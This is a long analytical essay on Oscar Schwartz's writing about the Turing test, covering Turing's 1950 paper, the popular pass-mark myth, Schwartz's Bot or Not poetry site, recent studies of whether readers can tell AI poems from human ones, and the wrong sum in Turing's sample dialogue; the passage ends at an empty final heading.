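# Oscar Schwartz on the Turing test and the myth around it

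## Turing's imitation game and Schwartz's writing about it

Oscar Schwartz is an Australian writer and poet who has written several times about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. In a 2019 essay for IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he suggested that the test may reveal less about the machine than about "whether we're willing to accept it as intelligent". He thought that Alan Turing, the English mathematician who devised the test, perhaps meant it more as a "philosophical provocation" than as something to carry out. How far that reading holds depends on Turing's paper, which differs in several places from what most people remember of it.

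### The game

Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it by defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if the ordinary use of those words settled the matter, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he called absurd. He replaced the original question with one about a game.

The game at first has no machine in it. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. C may ask either of them anything, for instance the length of their hair. A tries to bring about a wrong answer, so he might claim that his hair is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this gains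 her nothing, because the man can type the same words. Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter, so that voices would give nothing away. (Schwartz's retelling has handwritten notes and a Victorian parlour amusement behind the game. Turing's description has no Victorian pedigree.)

Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the part of A, and whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. "These questions replace our original, 'Can machines think?'", he wrote. The test compares how often the machine fools the interrogator with how often a man does. If men fool the interrogator 20 times in a hundred, a machine that does so 20 times has matched them, but if men do so 45 times, a machine that manages 30 has fallen short. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited the paper for a 2004 collection of Turing's work, points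 out that the game between the man and the woman is therefore part of the scoring, though readers often dismiss it as a distraction.

Turing was imprecise about whom the machine should imitate. Some commentators hold that it must impersonate a woman, because it replaces a man who was doing so. But later in the paper Turing gives the part of B to a man, and Copeland concludes that Turing probably never intended a test of impersonating women. In the usual modern form, a machine and a human each try to convince the interrogator (often called the judge by later writers) that they are the human.

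Turing saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise do something that counts as thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can in fact play well. A machine that loses the game may therefore still think, and Copeland infers from this that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking rather than a definition. Copeland compares it to spontaneous breathing, which shows that someone is alive, although a person may be alive without it.

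### The forecast

The 70 per cent figure that people attach to the test comes from a later part of the paper, where Turing states his own beliefs before answering nine objections. He believes that in about fifty years people will be able to programme computers to play so well that, after five minutes of questions, the average interrogator will have at best a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly. This is a forecast, and Turing does not say that the figure determines whether a machine thinks. A few lines later, he defends conjectures as useful to research, provided the writer makes clear that they are conjectures.

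The forecast is also fairly modest. An interrogator who guessed at random would be right half the time, so one who is right in 70 cases out of a hundred, and fooled in the other 30, still does much better than chance. Turing had in mind a storage capacity of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits, some six thousand times the 165,000 he gave for the computer then working at Manchester.

Turing also made a second forecast, which people quote less often. He expected that by the end of the century, educated opinion and the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, a sceptical essay in The New Atlantis, treats this as a contradiction, because Turing rejects common usage as a guide in 1950 and then appeals to it for the year 2000. But Turing was predicting how people would speak, not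 offering their future usage as proof that machines think, and he had just called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". This forecast is closer to Schwartz's theme than the first, since it concerns what people will be ready to say.

Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, distinguish Turing's test from his prediction about the year 2000. They argue that the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted in the test, and that Turing fixed values only for his prediction. The prediction could have been badly wrong and the test still a good one. They add that it would take a reasonably large number of trials to show that an average interrogator has no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification, which rules out most one-off contests with a handful of judges.

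### The popular version

In the version of the Turing test most people know, a machine chats with some judges, and if it fools enough of them, usually 30 per cent, it passes and we must grant that it thinks. Ball's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* describes the common view similarly, as the belief that a machine that passes has crossed a significant threshold. This story could be called the myth of the test, though the phrase is not Schwartz's.

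The 30 per cent pass mark comes from subtracting Turing's 70 per cent from a hundred and treating his forecast as a threshold. Even the roboticist Rodney Brooks gets the figure wrong, writing that Turing expected a computer to have a 70 per cent chance of fooling a person, which is more than double the actual forecast. The popular story also omits the comparison with the man and the woman, and largely replaces "thinking" with "intelligence". Brooks notes that "intelligence" occurs only once in the body of Turing's paper, where it refers to a person trying to build the machine.

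Still, the story has some basis in Turing's own words. He used the word "test" in 1950, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) gives the pages. He also dropped the third player at one point, when he compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination to find out whether a candidate has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". In a 1952 discussion that Copeland quotes, he said that the machine would pass only if its pretence was "reasonably convincing". The idea of an exam that a machine could pass therefore goes back to Turing, but the fixed pass mark and the certificate of intelligence do not.

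One recorded step in the spread of the story came in 1956, when the editor James Newman reprinted Turing's paper in *The World of Mathematics*, an anthology read far more widely than *Mind*, the philosophy journal that first published it. According to The New Atlantis, Newman "silently re-titled" the paper "Can a Machine Think?". A contents list from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) confirms the new title and shows the same question in the heading of that part of the anthology, which also includes papers by John von Neumann and Claude Shannon. The new title was a singular version of the question Turing set aside on the paper's first page. The New Atlantis describes the change as a foretaste of later confusion, which is fair, though we can't tell from the title how many readers it misled. The New Atlantis also prints the singular form inside a quotation from Turing, who wrote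 "Can machines think?".

Expert readers were turning the game into a definition in the same year. Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that, on Turing's proposal, a machine counts as capable of thinking if it deceives a human questioner for a reasonable time. They objected that a machine could in principle deceive any questioner by looking up its replies in a table of every exchange that could occur in a conversation of a given length. The table would be astronomically large but finite, and hardly anybody would say that such a machine thinks. Copeland replies that this defeats a definition, which has to hold in every possible world, but not a criterion for the actual world, where nobody could store such a table or search it in time. His reply seems right as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much a success in the actual world would prove.

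### Dennett's defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that passing the Turing test would prove a great deal. Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, a reprint of a 1985 essay, defended the test against people who he believed had misunderstood it. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a message to an early AI mailing list, copied out the central passage. In Dennett's account, Turing wanted "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", not a research tool for psychologists. The test was meant to be so hard that even the sternest sceptic would have to accept the result and stop arguing over definitions, but philosophers took it as a pretext for more of the same arguments.

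Dennett's case rests on the unrestricted test, in which the interrogator may bring up anything. Turing's example of a viva voce shows what this demands. The interrogator asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it compared someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants that comparison. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. A program with a stock of canned phrases would soon fail under such questioning, especially as the interrogator could change the subject to something like chess at any time.

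Dennett also concluded that weakened versions of the test were widespread. He later spent three years chairing the committee behind one of them, the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs that began in 1991. In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, he called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version". Much of the evidence against the popular test therefore doesn't count against Dennett's position, because a weak program that fools a few careless judges for five minutes has not taken the test he was defending.

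Dennett and Schwartz disagree about the judge. In *Turing's Brainchild*, a later introduction to the 1950 paper, Dennett compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns "delicate and unreliable judgments into indisputable results". He thus treats the judges as a good instrument. But a net settles arguments because the rules of basketball already fix what counts as a basket. Turing fixed no number of judges or trials, and his one standard, how often interrogators are wrong when a man and a woman play, depends on how sharp the interrogators are. The result therefore still depends on the judge, which leaves room for Schwartz's view.

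### Schwartz's work on the test

Schwartz comes from Melbourne. According to Faber Writing Academy's *Oscar Schwartz*, his journalism has appeared in publications including *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* and *Harper's*, and his first poetry collection is *The Honeymoon Stage*. His interest in Turing grew out of a doctorate on whether a computer can write poetry. He and Benjamin Laird made Bot or Not, a website where readers guess whether a human or a computer wrote a poem. Schwartz discussed the site in his TEDxSydney talk "Can a Computer Write Poetry?", which TED released on 20 January 2016, according to TheTVDB's *Can A Computer Write Poetry?* (2017). Amara's transcript shows that he attributed a pass mark of 30 per cent to Turing in the talk.

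The thesis followed in 2017, in Monash University's repository. In *A History of Computational Poetics*, Schwartz (2017) argued that making poems by computation is an ancient practice, and traced it from divination rituals in China and West Africa to poetic bots on Twitter. That February he had given a literary magazine the popular version of Turing's idea, without the number. He told Monaghan (2017), in *Structo talks to Oscar Schwartz*, that if you cannot tell whether your conversation partner is a human or a computer, the computer "can be said to be intelligent".

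The 70 per cent figure appeared again a year later in *Competing Visions for AI* (Schwartz 2018), an article in the journal *Digital Culture & Society*. The article contrasts two early ideas of what intelligent machines were for. In the automative vision, which Schwartz traced to Turing, computers imitate people and take over their activities. In the hybrid vision, which he drew from a 1960 paper by the American computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, humans and machines work as partners, each doing what they are good at. Schwartz wrote that, on Turing's view, it would be reasonable to say that a machine possessed intelligence if an average interrogator had no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Turing drew no such conclusion from the figure. Schwartz's footnotes cite the encyclopedia entry by Oppy and Dowe, which in its present form warns against this confusion.

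Schwartz began to develop his later claim in the same article. He wrote that assessing a computer's intelligence in Turing's way is "an act of normative judgment", in which a human measures the machine against an existing human standard. He also used the phrase "philosophical provocation", but to report the opinion of "many theorists" who were impressed by how hard the general test would be to pass.

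By 2019 Schwartz was using the phrase himself, qualified with a "perhaps". His essay in IEEE Spectrum, the third part of a six-part series on the history of AI, quotes Dennett on the conversation-stopper and then disagrees with him, mainly because of a wrong sum in one of Turing's sample dialogues. Other evidence better supports the idea that Turing intended a provocation. When he imagined a reader asking why nobody should try the experiment straight away, he answered that he was asking about "imaginable computers", not the ones available. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted by Copeland, remembered him reading passages of the paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and described it as propaganda more than a deep contribution to philosophy. But Gandy's recollection conflicts with Schwartz's reading in one respect. The propaganda was meant to persuade people that computers were capable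 of behaviour one must count as intelligent, so Turing was unlikely to be raising doubts about the machines.

Schwartz's second series for IEEE Spectrum that year covered the history of natural language processing, the branch of computing that handles human language. The fourth part, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World’s First Chatbot*, came out on 18 November 2019 and is about ELIZA, a 1960s program that users confided in. In it, he repeats the popular version of Turing's proposal, that we can assume a computer is intelligent if it can hold a convincingly human conversation in text.

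## Computer poetry as a Turing test

Several years before his essays for IEEE Spectrum, Schwartz and Benjamin Laird built a Turing test of their own, a website called Bot or Not. It shows visitors a poem with a title but no author, asks them to choose between "bot" and "not", and then tells them whether they were right and how other people voted. Schwartz dates the site to 2013 in his TEDx talk and to 2014 in his interview with Monaghan. King-Slutzky writes in *Robopoetics* that it premiered at the Digital Writers' Festival. VICE described it at the time as a series of ten poems with a "Free Play" mode for practice.

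### The poems and the votes

Schwartz was not a programmer. He told Monaghan that he had asked computer poets for unpublished work, taken poems from free generators online, and made a few himself with simple tricks, such as running a sentence through about 150 languages in Google Translate until it degraded. None of these methods used machine learning.

A leaderboard ranked the poems in four lists: the most human-like and most computer-like poems by humans, and the same for poems by computers. Schwartz said in the talk that some computer poems had fooled 65 per cent of readers, and in the interview he said 66. Poetry Contingency's *Does steak love lettuce?*, a blog post about the leaderboard, gives a figure of 68 per cent for a poem by a program called JanusNode. In the list of the most computer-like human poems, 78 per cent of readers thought one by the contemporary poet Deanna Ferguson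 came from a computer, and poems by the American modernist Gertrude Stein ranked second and fifth.

Schwartz told Monaghan that readers were more likely to vote human if a poem rhymed or dealt with love, death or suffering. Women generally scored higher than men, especially late nineteenth-century women who wrote sentimental verse. Readers tended to attribute poems that seemed random or incoherent to a computer. The success of rhyme surprised Schwartz, because rhyme is one of the easiest features of verse to turn into a rule for a machine.

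### Gertrude Stein against RKCP

In the talk, the audience played three rounds by show of hands, using poems that are given in Amara's transcript. The first round paired a William Blake poem with a text an algorithm had made from one day of Schwartz's Facebook feed, and most people picked out Blake. The second paired Frank O'Hara with a program called Racter, and the audience split about evenly. Racter is an awkward example because Poetry Contingency mentions speculation that its programmers supplied detailed templates, in which case much of the coherence in its writing came from them.

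In the last round, people compared Stein's lines about flags and ribbons with a poem that begins "A wounded deer leaps highest". Far more people thought a human had written the second poem, but it came from RKCP (Ray Kurzweil's Cybernetic Poet), a program by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Schwartz jokingly concluded that by the logic of a "reverse Turing test", Stein is a computer. The joke counts against the popular version of the test, in which the judges' verdict settles what the author is. It doesn't count against Turing's own view, because he allowed that something may think and still lose the game.

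RKCP works by n-gram generation, which means choosing each word according to how often it follows the preceding words in a source text. In the simplest case the program looks back one word:

P(next word is *b*, given that the last word is *a*) = (number of times *a b* occurs) ÷ (number of times *a* occurs)

If "I" occurs 200 times in the source and "shall" follows it 30 times, the program will choose "shall" after "I" 15 per cent of the time. Schwartz called this one-word version "one-gram generation", though it is usually called a bigram model because it counts pairs of words. The program can also take more of the preceding words into account. After "shall I compare thee to a summer's", a program using only Shakespeare as its source will almost certainly choose "day". Schwartz told Monaghan that with too little context the output sounds like random language, and with too much it repeats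 the source. RKCP also analyses rhythm and the structure of poems.

The wounded deer poem drew on Emily Dickinson and leans towards repetition. Four of its ten lines, including the first, are hers word for word. RKCP also appears to have joined two of her poems at the word "is". One has "And then the brake is still", and another begins "When night is almost done, / And sunrise grows so near". RKCP's version runs "And then the brake is almost done, / And sunrise grows so near". Schwartz told the audience that the program had learnt from Dickinson, but not that it had kept whole lines of hers. People who heard a human voice in the poem were therefore partly right, and the contest was largely between Stein and Dickinson.

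Kurzweil had run a more orderly trial himself, described in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, in which he gave 16 judges 28 stanzas. Sixteen came from the program and twelve from Shelley, T. S. Eliot, William Carlos Williams and Kurzweil. He chose human stanzas that made sense on their own, which suited a program that could not sustain a theme. The 13 adults identified the source correctly 63 per cent of the time and the three children 48 per cent, about what the children would have scored by guessing. Experience of poetry made no clear difference in so small a group. The only adult with a lot of it got 25 per cent right, the lowest score. Reversing all of that judge's answers would have given 75 per cent, so he or she may have been able to tell the two kinds of stanza apart but mislabelled them.

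### What the votes are evidence of

Schwartz argued in the talk that a Turing test for poetry collects "opinions about what constitutes humanness" rather than really testing computers, since poetry algorithms are simple and have existed since about the 1950s. Blake had come out as more human than Stein, which is absurd as a fact about the two poets. Schwartz inferred that the category of the human is unstable, because people construct it from opinions and it changes over time. He compared the computer to a mirror, which gives Dickinson back when it is shown Dickinson. A yes-or-no test cannot settle what it means to be human, he said, and Turing had understood this and devised his test as a "philosophical provocation". Schwartz was using that phrase in his own voice, without the "perhaps", well before the 2019 essay.

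As Schwartz says, we can learn about the readers from their votes. But the votes also depend on the program, since the same audience that took RKCP for a human recognised the Facebook poem as a computer's work. It is more doubtful that the votes show the human to be an unstable category. The readers rewarded rhyme and sentiment, and 78 per cent of them agreed about Deanna Ferguson, so they seem to share quite a firm idea of human writing, which excludes a good deal of modernism. That idea may well change over time, but Schwartz reported no votes from different dates to show this. The comparison to a mirror fits RKCP almost literally, but it fits the Facebook poem less well, because the words came from people and most of the audience thought a machine had written it.

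A larger difference between Bot or Not and Turing's game is that readers can't question a poem. In Turing's dialogue about the sonnet, the interrogator judges the answers. Bot or Not readers judge only the poem, so a program that can't answer any questions can still do well.

The 65 per cent figure also describes the most successful poems, not computer poetry in general. Suppose a site had a hundred computer poems, each with an even chance of fooling any reader. With 50 votes per poem, the leader would score about 68 per cent through luck alone, and with 1,000 votes per poem it would score about 54. Schwartz said that thousands of people had taken the test, but not how many had voted on each poem. Nor did he explain in the talk or the interview how he chose among the available poems, and the participants were whoever came to the site. TED, in a quiz adapted from the talk, said that "some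 poems" had fooled 65 per cent of readers. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) omits that qualifier, citing Schwartz as having found that about 65 per cent of readers could not identify who wrote the poems, although it notes the lack of experimental control.

By the time of the interview, Schwartz had a more radical doubt. He had realised that people could carry out all the algorithms on paper by following instructions, though far more slowly, and this made the opposition between bot and human "suddenly seem irrelevant". The information theorist Claude Shannon had done one-word n-gram generation without a computer in the 1940s. As King-Slutzky recounts, he picked a word at random from a book, opened the book at another page, read on until he met the same word, and wrote down the word that came next. Then he repeated the process with the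 new word.

The example shows that "computer poem" refers more to a method than to a machine. But readers may still care, as Schwartz did, whether somebody chose the words in order to say something. He told King-Slutzky that poetry is "the art of communication", and that a poem somehow seems to communicate differently once you know that a computer wrote it. Shannon's experiment doesn't undermine the distinction Schwartz had in mind, because Shannon wasn't trying to tell anybody anything either.

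### Two pass marks from one forecast

Schwartz said in his TEDx talk that a computer passes the Turing test if it fools 30 per cent of people. His 2018 article expresses the pass mark as people being right at most 70 per cent of the time, which is another way of stating the same forecast by Turing. Poems on Schwartz's site had fooled 65 per cent of readers, so he told the TEDx audience that, by the logic of the test, a computer could "absolutely" write poetry.

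Kurzweil's results show how easy either pass mark would be to meet. His adult judges were right 63 per cent of the time, so RKCP would pass by the article's standard. By the talk's standard, 15 of its 16 stanzas would pass individually, since each fooled at least five of the 16 judges. Yet if a poem fools only 30 per cent of readers, most readers recognise it as mechanical. Kurzweil, who introduced Turing's test as a way of "certifying machine intelligence", was more cautious about setting a pass mark. He asked how many judges a machine needs to fool and how sophisticated they should be, but gave no answer.

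In the talk, Schwartz at least undermines his own pass mark by using the result to set up the absurd verdict on Stein. He doesn't do this in the article, where the pass mark supports a reading of Turing as someone who saw successful imitation as the goal.

### Turing against Licklider

Schwartz defines the automative vision of AI by this goal. A chess program, for instance, succeeds when nobody can tell its play from a person's. In Licklider's hybrid vision, people would set the goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, and computers would do the routine work. Schwartz also attributes to Licklider the objection that a computer built to imitate us can only do what we already do.

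Kurzweil represents the automative vision in poetry. He called his language models "poet personalities", tested whether readers could identify their poems as computer-written, and predicted that many leading artists would be machines by 2029. The American poet Charles Hartman represents the hybrid vision. He described decades of his experiments in *Virtual Muse* (1996). His first program, RanLines, stored twenty short lines and printed one at random whenever the user pressed the return key. Hartman liked the juxtapositions, which he thought no poet could produce because a poet's choices are never truly random.

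AutoPoet was more ambitious. Hartman compiled a dictionary that recorded the syllables, stress and part of speech of each word, generated lines from it with n-grams, and filtered out those that did not scan. The program produced grammatical verse on its own, but he was disappointed because he decided it was "imitation poetry", which called on all a reader's old habits and expectations and then let them down. He went back to collaboration. With a later program, Prose, he generated random but grammatical sentences, wrote footnotes commenting on them, and treated the sentences and notes together as the poem.

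Hartman's experience is the article's best evidence because he tried both approaches. It gives poets a good reason to prefer collaboration, but it doesn't show that imitation must fail, since AutoPoet may have been bad at it.

Schwartz's article has some support in Turing's words, but it may not be fair to him. Schwartz quotes Turing's remark that a computer might enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms", and that one could not even draw the line at sonnets. He leaves out what Turing said next in the original, published in *The Times* in June 1949, which was that the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. Turing was joking, but he probably wouldn't have made this joke if he thought machine poetry had to pass for human poetry. In his 1950 paper, too, Turing used imitation as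 a way of finding something out and didn't tell engineers to build copies of people.

The opposition between Turing and Licklider is also largely Schwartz's own. He presents Licklider as listing the shortcomings of Turing's vision, but says in a footnote that Licklider does not specifically mention Turing. In his 1960 paper, Licklider allows that machines may eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He expected the partnership between people and computers to be long but temporary. J. Nathan Matias composed Shakespearean verse by choosing from a program's suggestions for the next word, but expected a successful automated poet before long. Schwartz finds this expectation "telling" and contrasts Matias with Licklider, though Licklider held a similar view.

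The article is more careful when it separates Turing from Kurzweil. Turing's test covered every topic, Schwartz writes, so a machine that had mastered one skill was not necessarily any closer to passing. Kurzweil, however, treated success at poetry as a step towards general intelligence. This is right, so the faults of RKCP and its trial are poor evidence against Turing. The contrast between imitation and collaboration is still a useful way to sort computer poets, but it would work just as well if imitation were linked to Kurzweil instead of Turing.

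### Experiments with newer programs

Hartman's complaint that imitation lets readers down has held up less well. As late as 2016, the judges of a contest at Dartmouth College picked out the computer's sonnet every time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer or poet?*. Language models have since improved. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, gave non-expert readers poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets. The readers were right in 46.6 per cent of 16,340 judgements, and they judged the AI poems to be human-written more often than the poets' work.

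With that many judgements, guessing can't explain a score below 50 per cent. The readers were relying on misleading clues. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and easier to like, and that people mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. This is very close to what happened to Stein. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) objects to the quality of the AI poems. He may be right, but the result could still stand, because a banal poem can easily pass for human if readers expect people to write banal poems.

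An experiment by Marklová and colleagues best shows what Bot or Not lacked. They cut existing Czech poems at a natural break and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to add one stanza. They used its output without selection or editing, and paired it with the poet's own next stanza. Each of the 126 readers judged 16 stanzas and never saw both stanzas from a pair. They were right 45.8 per cent of the time overall, 51.4 per cent for nonsense verse and 40.2 per cent for modern poems. Readers who were confident or had a background in poetry did no better, though the sample included few professionals. Readers were wrong about 60 per cent of the time on the modern poems, so the unselected output of a 2025 model did about as well with them as the poems at the top of Schwartz's leaderboard, which had needed selection.

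Readers also liked the stanzas they believed were human far more than those they believed were AI (2.3 against 1.0 on the researchers' scale). But they rated the stanzas that AI had actually written higher than the human ones (2.0 against 1.4). Marklová and colleagues could not tell whether people disliked a stanza because they suspected a machine, or suspected a machine because they disliked it. Either way, readers' judgements of authorship were linked to their taste, which supports Schwartz's claim about what such votes measure.

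Readers with more literary backgrounds have not done much better. Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026), in *Creating a digital poet*, tested 50 humanities students and graduates, who labelled human poems human 54 per cent of the time and AI poems 52 per cent. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) reports that four readers with over ten years' schooling in classical Chinese poetry each judged 600 poems and could not reliably tell the AI poems from the human ones. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers who knew English poetry correctly identified about 45 per cent of AI poems and 42.5 per cent of human poems.

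The study by Tohar and colleagues also does not fit the 2018 article's division. They spent seven months teaching GPT-4 to write Hebrew poetry through workshop-style drafts, criticism and revisions, until it had a style and a pen name, Naomi Efron. They then selected the test poems to avoid near-duplicates and widen the range of subjects. This is much like the collaboration Licklider imagined, with people setting the aims and judging the results, yet the researchers tested the poems by asking whether readers could tell them from human work. They conclude that Turing's test can no longer reliably distinguish humans from machines. But their readers could not question Naomi Efron, so the finding applies only to reading finished poems.

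In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) asked 144 students at universities in Tokyo to judge haiku by people and by six language models. They said explicitly that they did not take indistinguishability as evidence of creativity. Students were more likely to call a haiku human when they rated it higher for qualities such as fluency and coherence, but they were no more likely to be right. That is good evidence for Schwartz's view that such tests gather opinions about humanness. His further claim, that they don't test the computers, is less well supported, because students did no better than chance with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 but recognised the work of three smaller models 59 to 67 per cent of the time.

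## The wrong sum in Turing's paper

In 2019 Schwartz made a similar claim about judges in *Turing's Error*, an IEEE Spectrum essay also titled "Why Alan Turing Wanted AI Agents to Make Mistakes". This time he started from a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem in the first sample dialogue of Turing's 1950 paper.

In the dialogue, a questioner asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh. The answerer declines, saying that poetry was never a strength. The questioner then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the answerer gives 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Finally, the questioner poses a simple chess problem, which the answerer solves in 15 seconds.

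Schwartz doubted that a brilliant mathematician had made the mistake by accident. He thought it was an "Easter egg", a hidden joke for alert readers, and connected it with a later passage in which Turing says that a machine could make mistakes on purpose. A judge who noticed the wrong sum would think a human had produced it, because people don't expect machines to fail at addition. Schwartz also cited two recent programs that imitated human weaknesses, and concluded that the test may assess whether we are willing to accept a machine as intelligent. He also suggested that intelligence may be "a quality constructed through social interaction".

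### The addition

| Column | Digits | Carried in | Total | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 6 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 7 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| Thousands | 4 + 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Ten thousands | 3 + 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who forgets the 1 carried into the hundreds gets 16 there instead of 17, writes 6, and still carries 1 into the thousands. Every other digit is correct, and the answer is 105621. The computer scientist Jeroen Fokker noticed this several years before Schwartz, and he too called the sum an Easter egg. In *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, he remarks that people easily miss a carry in a sum with so many.

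The dropped carry fits Schwartz's reading, since a writer who wanted a human-looking mistake might well choose this one. But Turing could also have dropped the carry by accident.

### Accident or design

There is some evidence that the wrong sum was an accident. Gandy remembered that Turing wrote the paper quickly, unlike his mathematical work. In the paper, Turing admits that he often calculates "in a hurried, slipshod fashion, taking risks". He also gives the storage capacity of the Manchester computer as about 165,000 and, a few lines later, adds up its parts to get 174,380. The printer could also have been at fault, because only one digit of the sum is wrong. Copeland found other apparent misprints in the journal's text, including "infinitive" where Turing probably meant "infinite". The typescript might have settled the matter, but it is lost.

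The evidence that the error was deliberate is better. Just after the dialogue, Turing remarks that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his poor arithmetic. It would be quite a coincidence if the slow and inaccurate sum a few lines earlier were an accident. In the later passage about deliberate mistakes, he adds that a faulty machine would probably reveal itself by choosing an unsuitable sort of mistake. He had therefore considered which mistakes would look human, and a dropped carry is a good example. The slip is probably deliberate, but Schwartz gives a poor reason for thinking so, which is that Turing was brilliant.

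Fokker finds a second hidden joke in the chess problem. The notation, standard in Britain at the time, doesn't specify which side of the board the rook is on or who is playing White. This leaves four possible positions, and the reply rook to R8 is checkmate in all of them. Fokker thinks Turing planned this, partly because of the Easter egg in the sum, so the chess problem can't be independent evidence about the sum. He admits that he noticed the ambiguity only when he translated the problem into modern notation, so Turing may have missed it too.

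### The unnamed answerer

Schwartz says that a computer is answering the questions, but Turing doesn't say so. He introduces the exchange as "specimen questions and answers" and marks the speakers only Q and A. A is also his label for the player whom the machine replaces, but beside Q it most naturally stands for "answer". But in the later dialogue about a summer's day, he makes clear that he is imagining a machine that writes sonnets. Copeland assumes that a machine is answering in both dialogues. Fokker leaves the question open and writes "he/she (or it)".

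If a person is answering, the wrong sum is an ordinary human mistake, not evidence of a programmer's trick. Schwartz's reading is plausible, but he states as fact that a machine is answering, and Turing doesn't say so. The omission may even support Schwartz's case that Turing meant to provoke. Readers who try to decide whether a person or a machine got the sum wrong are doing the interrogator's job, and Turing never tells them whether they are right.

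### Feigned mistakes and learnt ones

In the later passage, Turing answers people who say that machines cannot make mistakes. They argue that an interrogator could unmask the machine by setting it sums, because it would be too accurate. Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". He doesn't refer back to the sum in the earlier dialogue. His reply shows that perfect arithmetic need not give a machine away, but it doesn't show that making mistakes is a sign of intelligence.

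Turing immediately says that this reply is not sympathetic enough to the objection, and Schwartz leaves out what follows. Turing separates errors of functioning, which come from a mechanical or electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine working properly produces a false statement. For example, a machine that generalises from experience will sometimes generalise wrongly, without anyone having programmed the mistake as a disguise.

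Turing returns to the subject near the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Such a machine would acquire "human fallibility" without special coaching, because learnt processes never give completely certain results. The printed sentence has fallibility "omitted", which Copeland considers a misprint. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, keeps the word and takes it to mean that the teacher leaves fallibility out of the lessons. On either reading, the machine's mistakes come from learning. Turing tells readers to reconcile this with his earlier remarks on deliberate errors, but doesn't do so himself.

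Schwartz's title therefore fits only half of Turing's view. The wrong sum could belong to the other half. According to Fokker, Douglas Hofstadter raised the possibility in 1979 that the machine does arithmetic in a human way and simply got the sum wrong. In that case, a judge would learn something true about how the machine works from the mistake.

### Eugene Goostman and Google Duplex

Schwartz's first modern example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. At a contest at the Royal Society in June 2014, 33 per cent of the 30 judges took it for a human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. It was not the first even by the usual pass mark, since a program called PC Therapist had fooled five of ten judges in 1991. Schwartz repeats the critics' explanation that judges attributed the program's bad grammar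 and ignorance to the boy's age and limited English.

The program behind the character failed simple questions from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it replied "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?", and it gave almost the same answer about an ant.

Schwartz calls Goostman an enactment of Turing's idea, but the two machines deceive in different ways. Turing's machine hides its skill at arithmetic so that it doesn't lose the game by being too good at it. Goostman couldn't answer simple questions, and its character gave judges an excuse to overlook this. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure would be "a gross form of cheating", and concludes that a machine specially prepared for the test is not a valid player. This goes too far, because the machine in Turing's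 passage on mistakes is itself "programmed for playing the game". Still, Turing probably wouldn't have recognised Goostman as the kind of machine he had in mind.

The psychology of the judges also mattered less in Turing's scoring than in Warwick's. Karl MacDorman, a human-computer interaction researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Lie Like A Lady*, objected that Turing had a man and a computer compete at pretending to be a woman. Given Turing's later wording, MacDorman was too confident that the computer had to imitate a woman, but he was right that Warwick's contest lacked Turing's comparison with a human impostor. Warwick instead measured Goostman against Turing's forecast for the year 2000.

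The second example is Duplex, a Google voice assistant that impressed audiences in 2018 with its "umms and ahhhs". Schwartz reports that many people attributed these hesitations to hand-coding rather than thought. The hesitations aren't mistakes, so they resemble the 30-second pause more than the wrong sum. Turing also excluded voices from his game. Duplex is still a fair example of Schwartz's broader point that superficial signs of human weakness affect how people hear a machine.

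### Two sentences from 1948

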